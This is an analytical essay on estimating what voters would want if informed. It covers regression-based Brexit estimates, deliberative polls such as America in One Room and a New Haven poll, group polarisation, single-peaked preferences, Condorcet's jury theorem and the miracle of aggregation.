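In 2016, 51.9 per cent of British voters chose to leave the European Union, and politicians on both sides then appealed to the will of the people. In *As We Like It*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023) argue that this will consists of the preferences people would have reported if they had been informed. A vote based on a mistake may not express that will, just as Norma's choice of the yellow box did not show that she preferred pears to apples.

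Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen used a 2017 survey in which about 2,000 people took a six-question politics quiz and said how they had voted. They estimate that an informed electorate would have given Remain 58 or 59 per cent of the vote. Ahlstrom-Vij had earlier found smaller shifts using the same survey, and Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), in *Political Knowledge*, reports other shifts from a much larger 2019 survey. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the details.

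| Source | Survey | What the model holds constant, or what else differs | Shift towards Remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022 | 2017 | Demographics only | 6.3 points |
| | 2017 | Also party and union membership | 5.1 points |
| | 2017 | Also authoritarian attitudes | 2.5 points |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen | 2017 | Demographics, with reweighting | 10.6 points |
| | 2017 | Also party, with reweighting | 9.7 points |
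| Ahlstrom-Vij, 2023 | 2019 | Demographics, with reweighting | 4.3 points |
| | 2019 | The same, without 431 people whose votes fitted the model badly | 6.5 points |

All seven estimates favour Remain, and a shift of just under two points would have reversed the result. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates aren't independent, since they come from the same survey programme and use similar quizzes.

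The two largest estimates are also the least secure. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen measured the shift from the actual referendum result rather than from what their respondents reported, so any difference between the sample and the electorate counts as an effect of information. In the 2022 analysis, 49.4 per cent of respondents had reported voting Remain, compared with 48.1 per cent of actual voters. Only 26 per cent of the sample, roughly 540 people, got all six questions right. A percentage based on 540 people has a margin of error of about four points, and reweighting usually makes it larger.

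Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen anticipate the reply that British voters had plenty of information in 2016 and ignored it. They answer that their estimate is of how people would have voted if they had known the facts, not of what would happen if someone told them, since voters might refuse to believe what they heard. This is the right way to understand an idealised preference, but it makes the estimate hard to check, because the model could still be right if researchers informed some Leave voters and their votes didn't change.

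Ahlstrom-Vij goes further in the 2022 paper and proposes "modelled democracy", in which everyone would vote and take a quiz, and estimates of their informed preferences would decide the election. He argues that this is more equal than it sounds, because poorer and less educated voters tend to know less about politics and so are less able to vote for what they want. But the estimates would have to be very reliable before anyone let them overturn a vote. In a close referendum, the result could depend on which model in the table was used.

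### Are informed people otherwise the same?

In the town example, 80 of the 100 high-scoring bus users support the charge. But 60 of the 100 might be committed environmentalists who gave up their cars on principle, follow local politics closely, and would all support the charge whatever they scored on a quiz. Suppose half of the other 40 support it. If there are no such environmentalists among the 400 low-scoring bus users, information would raise their support only from 40 to 50 per cent, not to 80. The town's informed support would then be 150 drivers, 80 high-scoring bus users and 200 low-scoring ones, or 43 per cent. The information effect would shrink from 14 points to 2, and the charge would lose.

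Researchers can deal with this by measuring environmentalism and adding it to the equation. It is hard to know which traits to add, though. Omitting a trait that influences both what people know and how they vote, like environmentalism in the town, distorts the estimate. But researchers should leave out a trait that knowledge changes, because holding it constant removes part of knowledge's effect on votes. Party loyalty could be either kind. Learning what the parties stand for may lead someone to change party, and loyal supporters may learn more because they enjoy following their side.

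In the Brexit estimates, adding authoritarian attitudes to the model cut the shift from 5.1 points to 2.5. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the larger figure is better, because being informed affects whether an authoritarian disposition develops and how people express it. Yet he also cites evidence that the disposition is probably innate, in which case it comes before any political knowledge and looks more like the environmentalism of the bus users. He suggests averaging over a range of reasonable models, which is sensible when the models err in different directions but doesn't help if they all leave out the same trait.

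The choice of which traits to hold constant is partly philosophical. A model that holds nothing constant estimates what an average informed person would want, not what you would want, while one that holds all your attitudes constant assumes from the start that being informed would not change them. Philosophers face the same choice when they decide whether a person's fundamental values may change during idealisation.

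Reweighting makes informed and uninformed people more comparable on the traits that researchers have measured. They use traits such as age, income and education to estimate each person's chance of getting full marks, then give more weight to informed people whose chance was low. In the town, a bus user has a one in five chance of being a high scorer, so each high-scoring bus user counts as five people. After reweighting, income and education no longer predict who is informed, much as in a randomised experiment. Unlike randomisation, though, reweighting doesn't balance traits that nobody measured. It may even make those traits matter more, because it gives the most weight to people who are informed despite a low estimated chance, and someone like a school dropout with full marks on a politics quiz is probably unusual in other ways too.

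### Following people as they learn

Surveys that interview the same people more than once help with these estimates. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon used such surveys, conducted during election campaigns, to match voters who became better informed with voters who looked the same at the start but did not. In the United States, the two groups had different voting intentions in September, but the difference was no longer significant on election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference lasted until the vote. Sekhon attributes this contrast to parties, interest groups and polls, which in established democracies give inattentive voters enough cues to vote as attentive ones do.

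This casts some doubt on Bartels's five-point effect for incumbents, part of which may come from lasting differences between people who follow politics and people who don't. But people learn much less during a campaign than the gap between a poor score and a perfect one, so Sekhon's matched voters could agree with each other and still differ from fully informed voters. Sekhon also points out that attentive and inattentive voters may make the same mistakes. If everyone in the town overestimates how many people would stop driving because of the charge, comparing high and low scorers won't reveal the error.

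Sekhon also does not think that any data could show how an election would go if everyone were informed, because candidates, parties and the news media would all behave differently. This is an equilibrium effect, like those in the tax games, which the simulations leave out. Ahlstrom-Vij agrees that parties facing informed voters would change their programmes, and sees this as a further effect of information that the present estimates do not include. His view seems fair if the aim is to find out what people wanted from the options they actually had, but not if the aim is to predict what would happen in a better-informed democracy.

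A more direct test is to inform a sample of voters and see whether their opinions change as the model predicts. The political scientist Patrick Sturgis has made this kind of comparison using a deliberative poll.

### Preferences that lead to knowledge

People may also know a lot about something because they already like it. In *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a post on Bet On It, Caplan observes that people who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, and that it would be silly to conclude that everyone else would want reptiles if they were informed. He thinks this is a bigger problem for shopping than for politics, since hardly anyone studies international trade for fun. But it seems a real problem for Brexit, because the survey took place a year after the vote, and people who cared most about the EU had good reason to follow politics in the meantime.

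He also cautions that individual tastes matter more for shopping than for voting. Everyone lives under the same trade policy, so for a vote we only need to know how information would change the *distribution* of preferences. But shoppers choose for themselves, and some would keep buying Bayer however much they learned.

Experts may also differ from the public in values and interests. Caplan writes that informed preferences are generally more socially liberal and economically conservative than actual ones, and admits that this suits him as a libertarian. His adjustments for income, party and ideology make it less likely that economists are just defending their own interests. But they don't rule out that people who find markets appealing are more likely to become economists, or that economists trained on the same textbooks share the same errors. The comparison is more convincing on questions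 where other evidence supports the economists, such as the size of the foreign aid budget, than where their agreement is the only evidence.

Political knowledge may also make people dogmatic. Studies by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge suggest that knowledgeable people are better at arguing away facts they dislike. Ahlstrom-Vij replies with a simulation in which people receive 100 claims, each from one of two parties. Uninformed people believe every claim, while informed people believe only those from their own party. If 30 of the claims are true, the uninformed end up with 30 truths and 70 falsehoods, a net score of −40, and the informed end up with about 15 truths and 35 falsehoods, a net score of −20. Dogmatism therefore helps when most claims are false. However, the informed people in this simulation do better only because they believe fewer claims, not because they are better at telling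 truth from falsehood, and that is a poor reason to treat what they want as what everyone would want.

### What the quizzes measure

In these estimates, people count as "fully informed" if they answer every question correctly on a civics quiz, typically about who holds which office and where the parties stand. Arthur Lupia calls such quizzes elitist and asks what good it does an ordinary citizen to know the name of the Chief Justice. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that Lupia confuses testing people with teaching them. A doctor can diagnose an illness from a symptom that is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Similarly, voters don't need to know that the House of Commons has more than 100 members, but people who follow politics usually know it. People who know a lot about one area of politics also tend to know a lot about others, and quizzes with as few as five questions give much the same results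 as longer ones.

This is a good defence of using the quiz to find people who follow politics, but it doesn't show that they know what matters for a particular decision. A voter could get all six questions right in 2017 and still be badly wrong about how leaving the EU would affect trade. Gilens's experiments also suggest that general knowledge isn't enough, since learning specific facts changed the views of even people who had a lot of it. The estimates therefore show what politically attentive people would want, given whatever mistaken beliefs they hold.

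Short quizzes are also noisy. The 2019 estimate used four true-or-false questions, so someone who guessed every answer would have a one in sixteen chance of counting as fully informed. Weith, in a thesis on knowledge measures in democracies around the world, finds that technical features of the questions account for more than half of the variation in the measures' reliability, though the modelling techniques that Bartels and others use can avoid the problem. Instead of a quiz, Bartels used interviewers' ratings of how informed each person seemed. Sekhon reports that these ratings have a reliability of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for a special battery of 27 questions, and Sekhon's own results hardly change with the measure used.

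### Facts, causes and habits of thought

Even if informed people were otherwise the same as everyone else, a general knowledge score would not show which of their advantages made the difference. Suppose researchers compared patients who ask for antibiotics for a cold with pharmacists who have colds. They would correctly predict that Patients A, B and C would all decline the drug if they had a pharmacist's expertise, but a doctor couldn't use the comparison to work out which of them needed a figure, which an explanation and which a reminder. The researchers would probably be wrong about Patient D, who hardly minds side effects and would still want the drug.

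Bronnenberg and colleagues use "information" to cover knowing more facts, knowing which facts are relevant and knowing how to reach a good decision, and they acknowledge that their analysis can't determine which of these matters most. They cite an experiment by Cox and colleagues (1983) in which telling shoppers that painkillers had similar active ingredients had no discernible effect on what they bought, which suggests that facts alone may not be enough. Pharmacists may avoid Bayer because they understand why the active ingredient is what counts, or because they trust the claim that the ingredients are similar more than ordinary shoppers do.

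According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus thinks that being informed includes ways of thinking and background knowledge that take more than a few days to acquire. On that view, the score is useful because it reflects all of these together, so Althaus would not see this as a flaw. But then "information effect" is a misleading name, since part of the effect may come from correcting false beliefs, part from better causal models, and part from years of practice at thinking about politics.

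Experiments can separate the effects of information from those of deliberation. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes one in which clear information about policies made people less likely to follow their party's line, while encouraging them to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. This doesn't show that reflection is unimportant, because a prompt to think harder is a weak substitute for a lifelong habit. Surveys could also test knowledge of present facts, knowledge of the likely results of policies, and careful reasoning, and researchers could enter each score as a separate variable in their statistical model. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so researchers would need very large samples to tell the effects apart.

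### Paying people to inform themselves

*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) proposes paying people to predict one another's answers, instead of using the preferences of people who happen to be informed. To find out what a new product is worth to the public, researchers would first offer participants a large reward for predicting the average amount people will say they would pay. Participants would then state their own amounts, under rules that make honesty their best strategy.

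If you expect others to find out what the product is worth to them, finding out what it is worth to you helps you predict what they will say. Everyone then has a reason to investigate the product, and the remaining errors are unrelated, so they cancel out in a large group. If nobody expects anyone else to investigate, people may all rely on first impressions. Camara and colleagues prove that even then, the estimate is no worse than one the researchers could have made from those first impressions alone.

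A similar scheme for a citizens' assembly would have members bet on the margin of a vote before they cast their votes. Members could learn whatever they found most useful, whether a fact, a causal explanation or a clearer idea of their own priorities, so nobody would have to write a quiz. The proofs assume that the organiser can spend unlimited money and that people can discover their own values at some finite cost. For products, the guarantee covers only the average value. Camara and colleagues show that no scheme can offer the same guarantee for how many people would buy at a given price.

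## Deliberative polls

Researchers can inform a random sample of the public and ask them what they want, instead of estimating what informed people would want. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll for this purpose. Organisers first survey the sample and invite its members to a weekend of discussion. Those who accept receive briefing papers with the arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views checks these papers for balance beforehand. Participants talk in small, randomly assigned groups with moderators who don't share their own opinions, and each group agrees on questions for panels of opposing experts. At the end, participants answer the original survey questions again in private.

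Ideally, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating in between, so that organisers can distinguish the effects of deliberation from those of events in the news. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025) describes a poll on regulating automated decisions about jobs, health care and housing, in which organisers compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273.

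A deliberative poll aims to find out what each person wants after a fair hearing of both sides. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, who have to agree on recommendations, participants don't have to agree on anything, and moderators discourage even a show of hands. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) describe the ultimate target as a person's "full-consideration" attitude, the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. A weekend of deliberation can't produce this ideal preference, so a deliberative poll reveals informed preferences at best.

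### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three stayed to the end. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares the participants with a control group of 844, whose views hardly changed. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The table gives average ratings for eight of the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply.

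| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.5 → 5.7 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
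| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 5.7 → 5.4 | 3.3 → 3.3 |

Some of these shifts were very large. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and the share of Democrats who wanted bonds for newborns fell from 62 to 21 per cent. On 20 of the 26 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer together than in the control group, or ended up on the same side. They moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals.

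Participants who began at 0 or 10 moved towards each other on all 26 proposals. This is weak evidence on its own, because someone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards. But the control group had the same limit, and the participants moved significantly further than it did on every proposal, so the weekend must have had some effect.

Views on the estate tax barely changed, whereas Kuziemko and colleagues had found that a few facts about who pays it changed many people's minds. This may be because the question stated that the tax applied to individuals worth at least $11 million. If so, participants had learned the crucial fact before giving their first answer and had little left to correct over the weekend.

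### A year later

The follow-up, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after the event, participants' scores had returned most of the way to their starting values, and the remaining change was no longer clearly different from the control group's.

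Fishkin and colleagues don't regard it as a problem for consulting the public if participants' opinions change back after the weekend, since memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news. Their argument is good if participants forgot what they had learned. It is weaker if the weekend's friendly atmosphere had changed their opinions, because the later answers may then be a better guide to what they want. Testing participants on the arguments they heard, as well as asking for their opinions again, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

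Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing, and had become more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. The effect on voting was largest among people with policy scores between 3 and 5, slightly to the left of centre. Perhaps these people had started to vote for the party whose policies they already preferred.

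If so, deliberation had improved their choice of means without permanently changing their policy views. But I would be cautious about a gap of this size. The participants were willing to spend a long weekend talking about politics with strangers, while the control group only had to fill in questionnaires. The two groups began with similar attitudes to people they disagreed with, and gave similar answers to most questions on political knowledge. Fishkin and colleagues also used the control group to predict participants' votes from their party, policy views, feelings about both candidates and other traits. The predictions were about right for most participants, but underestimated support for Biden among those with middling scores. Some of the raw gap may therefore reflect who took part, and no adjustment can rule out unmeasured differences.

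A later event in the series brought together 175 Pennsylvania voters. According to the organisers' announcement, Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25 to 50 per cent, and support for free college tuition fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Opinion on similar proposals had moved in the same directions in Dallas, so either result is less likely to be a fluke of one sample. Support for military help to Taiwan in the event of a Chinese invasion rose from 35 to 69 per cent. The announcement gives only participants' before-and-after figures, so it can't show how much their opinions would have changed without the event.

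### Do the regression estimates agree?

Deliberative polls can check estimates that use well-informed people to predict what everyone else would want if they knew more. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both methods to the same respondents. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects preferences across a range of prominent policy areas. This counts against the theory of "low-information rationality", that people who know little can use cues and shortcuts to reach much the same opinions as people who know a lot.

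The methods agree about whether information matters, but they could still disagree about what an informed public would want. America in One Room, held in Dallas, allows a rough comparison. Caplan had concluded from regression estimates that informed preferences are more socially liberal and more economically conservative than actual ones. The Dallas participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on immigration, which fits his conclusion. They also moved to the left on health care, which fits less well if we count health care as an economic issue.

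The methods are likely to give different results on some questions. In the town with the proposed driving charge, the regression predicted that information would raise low-scoring bus users' support from 40 to 80 per cent, but the true figure might be only 50. A deliberative poll could help to settle this, because it would inform the low scorers without changing their other characteristics.

However, the comparison has to allow for how much people learn. In a poll in New Haven, Connecticut, participants' average score on a factual quiz rose from 37 to 59 per cent, about a third of the way to full marks. If the same happened in the town, even a perfect regression would predict a rise only from 40 to about 53 per cent, and a researcher who expected 80 would wrongly conclude that the regression had failed. The methods also differ in what people learn, since the regression assumes that they gain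 everything that goes with following politics, while the poll teaches them about a few proposals and adds two days of conversation.

### Reading, listening, talking and thinking

A deliberative poll combines several corrections. Someone who changes their mind might have read a fact in the briefing papers, heard an expert explain what a policy would do, listened to another participant, or thought about the question for the first time. These are different reasons to prefer the later answer.

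A 2002 poll in New Haven separated some of the effects of deliberation. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010), 132 people discussed the future of the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Half of the groups discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. Everyone answered the survey before the event, midway through and at the end. The opinion scores below run from −1 (keep local control of the revenue) to +1 (share it voluntarily or with encouragement from the state).

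| | Opinion: before, midway, end | Quiz on revenue sharing: before, midway, end |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed revenue sharing first | −0.15, +0.16, +0.25 | 24%, 64%, 67% |
| Discussed the airport first | −0.07, −0.09, +0.23 | 27%, 34%, 52% |

Farrar and colleagues randomly assigned which half of the participants discussed revenue sharing first. By the midway survey, both halves had received the same papers on the issue and had had the same time to read them and talk to their families, but only the half that had discussed it in a session had changed its opinion. The other half made a similar change after its own session. Because the order was random, this is strong evidence that something in the sessions caused the change.

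It is weaker evidence that reading doesn't matter. Before their session on revenue sharing, the people who had discussed the airport first got only 34 per cent of the questions right, so they may have barely looked at the papers. What we learn is that posting people a briefing is not enough, which is a different thing from learning that its contents would not have moved them. (Fishkin and colleagues make a similar point when they cite earlier polls in which information alone changed little.)

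The airport results look different. By the midpoint, support for expanding the airport over closing it to passengers had dropped by 0.17 among those who had discussed the airport and by 0.08 among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the change probably came from reading and talking at home. The airport was also a familiar subject. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on its expansion in the previous year and only seven that mentioned revenue sharing. People who had already heard most of the arguments may have learned less from hearing them again.

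Each session included both group discussion and questions to experts, so Farrar and colleagues can't say which had more effect. Comparing groups is one way to find out. If every group hears the same experts and reads the same papers, but some groups end up further apart than their starting views would predict, discussion is the most likely reason. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applied it to a large randomised experiment.

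The effect of reflection alone is the hardest to isolate. The Dallas control group answered the same questions twice with almost no change, so asking people again isn't enough to make them reconsider. But the group had little reason to think about their answers in between. Fishkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgements. The prospect of a discussion might therefore cause some of the change in opinion before anyone has spoken. To test this, organisers could tell some participants that they would have to defend their views, give them a quiet weekend to prepare, and survey them just before the discussion.

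In Dallas, some changes of opinion look like corrections of means, because participants raised consequences that a person could have overlooked or misjudged. Democrats who cooled on expensive programmes mentioned the national debt, and some of those who turned against a national $15 minimum wage thought it took no account of regional differences. The changes on immigration are less clear. No undocumented immigrants took part, because everyone was a registered voter, but many participants talked about undocumented relatives and acquaintances. Such stories can show people what a policy would do to someone, but they can also lead people to give one vivid, true fact more weight than it deserves, which was Gibbard's worry.

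### Majorities that go round in circles

Even if everyone has a settled preference, a majority may not. Suppose the town has three options: no charge, a low charge or a high charge. A third of the voters hold each of these rankings:

- Greens: high, low, none.
- Moderates: low, none, high.
- Sceptics: none, high, low. They would rather not have a charge, but think that a low one would annoy drivers without reducing traffic.

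In pairwise votes, the greens and the sceptics choose the high charge over the low one, the greens and the moderates choose the low charge over none, and the moderates and the sceptics choose no charge over the high one. Each option loses to another by two to one, which is called a majority cycle. The result taken as the "will of the people" then depends on which pair the council puts to the vote last.

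Suppose the sceptics become convinced that a low charge would do some good, and change their ranking to none, low, high. The low charge then beats both the others by two to one. Nobody's first choice has changed, but everyone's preferences are now single-peaked, meaning that we can arrange the options on a line (none, low, high) so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur when all preferences are single-peaked along the same line.

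Real electorates never meet this condition perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come. Let n be the number of people and m the size of the largest group whose preferences are all single-peaked along one line. Then

S = m / n.

In the town, S is 2/3 before the sceptics change their minds and 1 afterwards. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) compared preferences before and after several deliberative polls and found that S generally rose. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Growing agreement on the best option did not fully explain the increase.

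In New Haven, S rose much more for revenue sharing (from 0.52 to 0.80) than for the airport (from 0.77 to 0.81). With three options, as for the airport, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked along any given line, so random rankings would score about 0.67. With four options, as for revenue sharing, only eight of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked, so random rankings would score about 0.33. The public's preferences on revenue sharing therefore started out well short of single-peaked but clearly not random, and the weekend brought them much closer to single-peaked.

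The practical benefit may be smaller than the theory suggests. A higher S makes a cycle less likely, but in New Haven one option on each issue could already beat every other in a majority vote before deliberation. For the airport, this was expansion, and it stayed the winner throughout. For revenue sharing, deliberation changed the winner from sharing with state incentives to voluntary sharing.

A single-peaked preference is also not always better informed. If a low charge would annoy drivers without reducing traffic, the sceptics' original ranking was sensible, and they would have been wrong to give it up. Farrar and colleagues mention that participants may just adopt the ordering of options conventional among politicians. In that case S would rise because people had learned how others order the options, even if they understood the options no better.

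### Can the discussion distort people's views?

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to lean further that way afterwards. He calls this the law of group polarisation. Suppose ten of a group's 13 members mildly favour the driving charge. Most of the arguments they hear will be in favour, including some that are new to them, and anyone who wants to fit in has a reason to sound a little keener than the last speaker. By the end, the group may strongly favour the charge without having properly considered the case against it.

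Deliberative polls should reduce both pressures, because the briefing papers supply the missing arguments and participants give their final answers in private. To test this, Luskin and colleagues examined 21 polls in which 372 small groups discussed 139 issues between them, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three kinds of distortion.

| Possible distortion | What would show it | Share of cases | Average size |
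|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Members' views become less spread out | 59.5% | +0.013 |
| Polarisation | The group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | The average moves towards the initial views of men, or of better-educated or richer members | 44.7–48.5% | −0.015 to +0.008 |

Groups were slightly more likely to moderate than to polarise, and slightly more likely to move away from their advantaged members than towards them. Their views converged more often than not, but by very little. In a typical group of 20, two people moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle would produce more convergence than the average. These effects were small even though people changed their minds. The average opinion on an issue moved by 0.092, several times as much as any of the three distortions.

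The averages hide some variety, since polarisation still occurred in 45 per cent of cases. Luskin and colleagues expect roughly this pattern if people are weighing the arguments on their merits, because good arguments should move groups away from the middle about as often as towards it. But movements in random directions would also average out to nearly zero, so the result is better evidence against systematic distortion than for good reasoning. It also applies only to this design. The researchers, who include Fishkin himself, note that other forms of deliberation sometimes produce strong distortions, and suspect that asking for a consensus or a public vote makes these more likely.

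"Domination" also has a narrow meaning here. A persuasive speaker who won over her whole group would count as dominating it only if her views matched those of the group's men, graduates or high earners. If confident speakers pulled their groups in different directions, their influence would show up mainly as homogenisation. There was only a little homogenisation, so such speakers probably didn't take over most groups, though they could still have swayed some.

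None of these measures would detect a slant in the briefing papers. Every group in a poll reads the same papers, so a misleading paragraph could move all of them the same way without making any group more uniform or bringing its views closer to those of its richer members. Whoever writes the papers also chooses which proposals to include and which consequences to mention. A committee of opponents should catch plain bias, but it may miss an assumption that both sides share. As Velleman points out, the same facts can be put in many ways, and this applies even to papers that everyone accepts as fair. Organisers could test for a slant by writing two sets of papers, having the committee approve both, and giving each set to a random half of the groups. If the two halves ended the weekend wanting different things, what the public "would want if informed" would depend partly on who wrote the papers.

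## Which errors cancel when preferences are added up

When we add up many people's preferences, the number of people who are wrong often matters less than whether they are wrong in the same direction. In a deliberative poll, for example, a misleading paragraph in the briefing papers can distort the result more than a dozen participants' private misunderstandings, which may push votes in different directions and partly cancel out.

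### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out the most favourable case for errors to cancel. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each person votes correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than ½, and independently of the others. Condorcet's jury theorem is that the majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and that its chance of being right approaches 1 as n grows.

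With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. For larger groups, a good approximation when p is close to ½ is

P = Φ(2(p − ½)√n),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the correct side leads by 20 votes on average, and chance typically moves the lead by about 32 votes either way. The majority is then right about 74 per cent of the time. The average lead grows in proportion to n but the chance variation only in proportion to √n, so a big enough electorate makes chance almost irrelevant.

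| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

We can't tell from the theorem which column a real electorate belongs in. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is if we have no evidence about the voters' competence. If all voters share one unknown p, which is as likely to be above ½ as below it, the majority in a huge electorate is as likely to be almost always right as almost always wrong. If instead each voter has a separate p, drawn at random from a range centred on ½, the probability that the conclusion holds is zero, because better and worse voters roughly offset each other and the correct side's lead doesn't reliably outgrow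 the chance variation. Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore needs evidence that voters do better than a coin toss on the question at hand.

Condorcet assumed a single correct answer, but people with different interests may have different informed preferences. Miller (1994), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, deals with this by counting a vote as correct if it is the one that the voter would cast if completely informed. Let M be the share of voters whose fully informed preference is for the more popular option. If everyone votes for what they would want if informed with probability p, that option's expected share is

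M* = pM + (1 − p)(1 − M).

In the town with the proposed driving charge, suppose that 55 per cent of voters would support the charge if informed, and that p is 0.7 for everyone. The charge then gets 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 45 = 52 per cent. The errors reduce its support by three percentage points, but it still has a majority.

This works only if the two sides are about equally good at recognising what they would want. If p is 0.6 for people who would support the charge and 0.8 for people who would oppose it, the charge gets 0.6 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 42 per cent of the vote. It loses even though everyone is more likely to be right than wrong and nobody has spread false information. This is a realistic worry in the town, because four in five bus users had low quiz scores, compared with two in five drivers.

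### The miracle of aggregation

The political scientist Philip Converse, and later Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro in *The Rational Public* (1992), argued that an electorate can do well even if most voters know nothing. Suppose 10 per cent of voters are informed and agree with one another, while 90 per cent guess. If the guesses split evenly, the informed choice wins by 55 to 45. This is called the miracle of aggregation. Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, describes a version in which only 1 per cent are informed. The guessers give each candidate about 49.5 per cent of the vote, so both have to compete for the informed 1 per cent.

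If the guessers lean 60 to 40 the wrong way, the informed choice gets 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 46 per cent and loses. More generally, let k be the share of voters who are informed and g the share of guessers who happen to choose correctly. The informed choice wins if

k + (1 − k)g > ½.

When 10 per cent of voters are informed, the better option wins if more than 44.4 per cent of the other voters choose it, so the informed voters can overcome a modest lean against it. When only 1 per cent are informed, the better option needs more than about 49.5 per cent of the other voters, and a lean of about half a percentage point is enough to defeat it. An electorate with very few informed voters can therefore make good decisions, but only if the other voters' errors cancel almost perfectly.

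Miller found both kinds of error in 127 multiple-choice tests taken by undergraduates. The average score was 62 per cent, but giving the most popular answer to every question would have earned an average of 87 per cent, so most wrong answers were evidently scattered. On some tricky questions, however, a large share of the class chose the same wrong answer, and later classes made the same mistake when Miller reused these questions.

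The American election surveys of 1984 and 1988 gave a similar result. Miller looked at 16 questions about which presidential candidate or party was more liberal, or which candidate favoured a certain policy more. On average, 51 per cent of people answered correctly and 10 per cent reversed the two. The rest saw no difference or gave no usable answer. Correct answers outnumbered reversed ones on all 16 questions.

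Miller then simulated votes in which people chose the candidate they *thought* was closer to their own position, and compared these with direct votes on each issue. The result differed on four of the 16 issues. In all four, the majority in the direct vote was below 55 per cent and the minority knew more about where the candidates stood. On aid to minorities in 1984, support for the more popular position fell from 54.3 per cent in the direct vote to 48.4 per cent in the candidate vote. Evenly spread mistakes account for 2.5 points of the fall, and the minority's better information for the other 3.4. The simulations take people's own positions as given, so they don't test the effect of mistakes about policies, only of mistakes about candidates.

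### Mistakes about facts

Suppose again that 55 per cent of the town would support the charge if informed. If a fifth of the voters on each side misread the ballot paper and vote for the opposite of what they want, support falls to 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 53 per cent. Now suppose these people read the ballot paper correctly but believe a newspaper's false report that the charge will be £15 rather than £5, and all vote against it. Only 11 per cent of voters cast a mistaken vote, compared with 20 per cent before, because the others in that fifth would have voted no anyway. But support falls to 44 per cent, which changes the result.

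Factual errors can also fall mostly in one direction without a common source. If foreign aid takes 1 per cent of the budget, a guess can be at most one percentage point too low, but it can easily be 20 points too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) similarly notes that unbiased grading is hardest when the true grade is at the top or bottom of the scale. This may partly explain why, according to a survey Caplan cites, Americans overestimate the budget shares of foreign aid and welfare and underestimate those of defence and Social Security.

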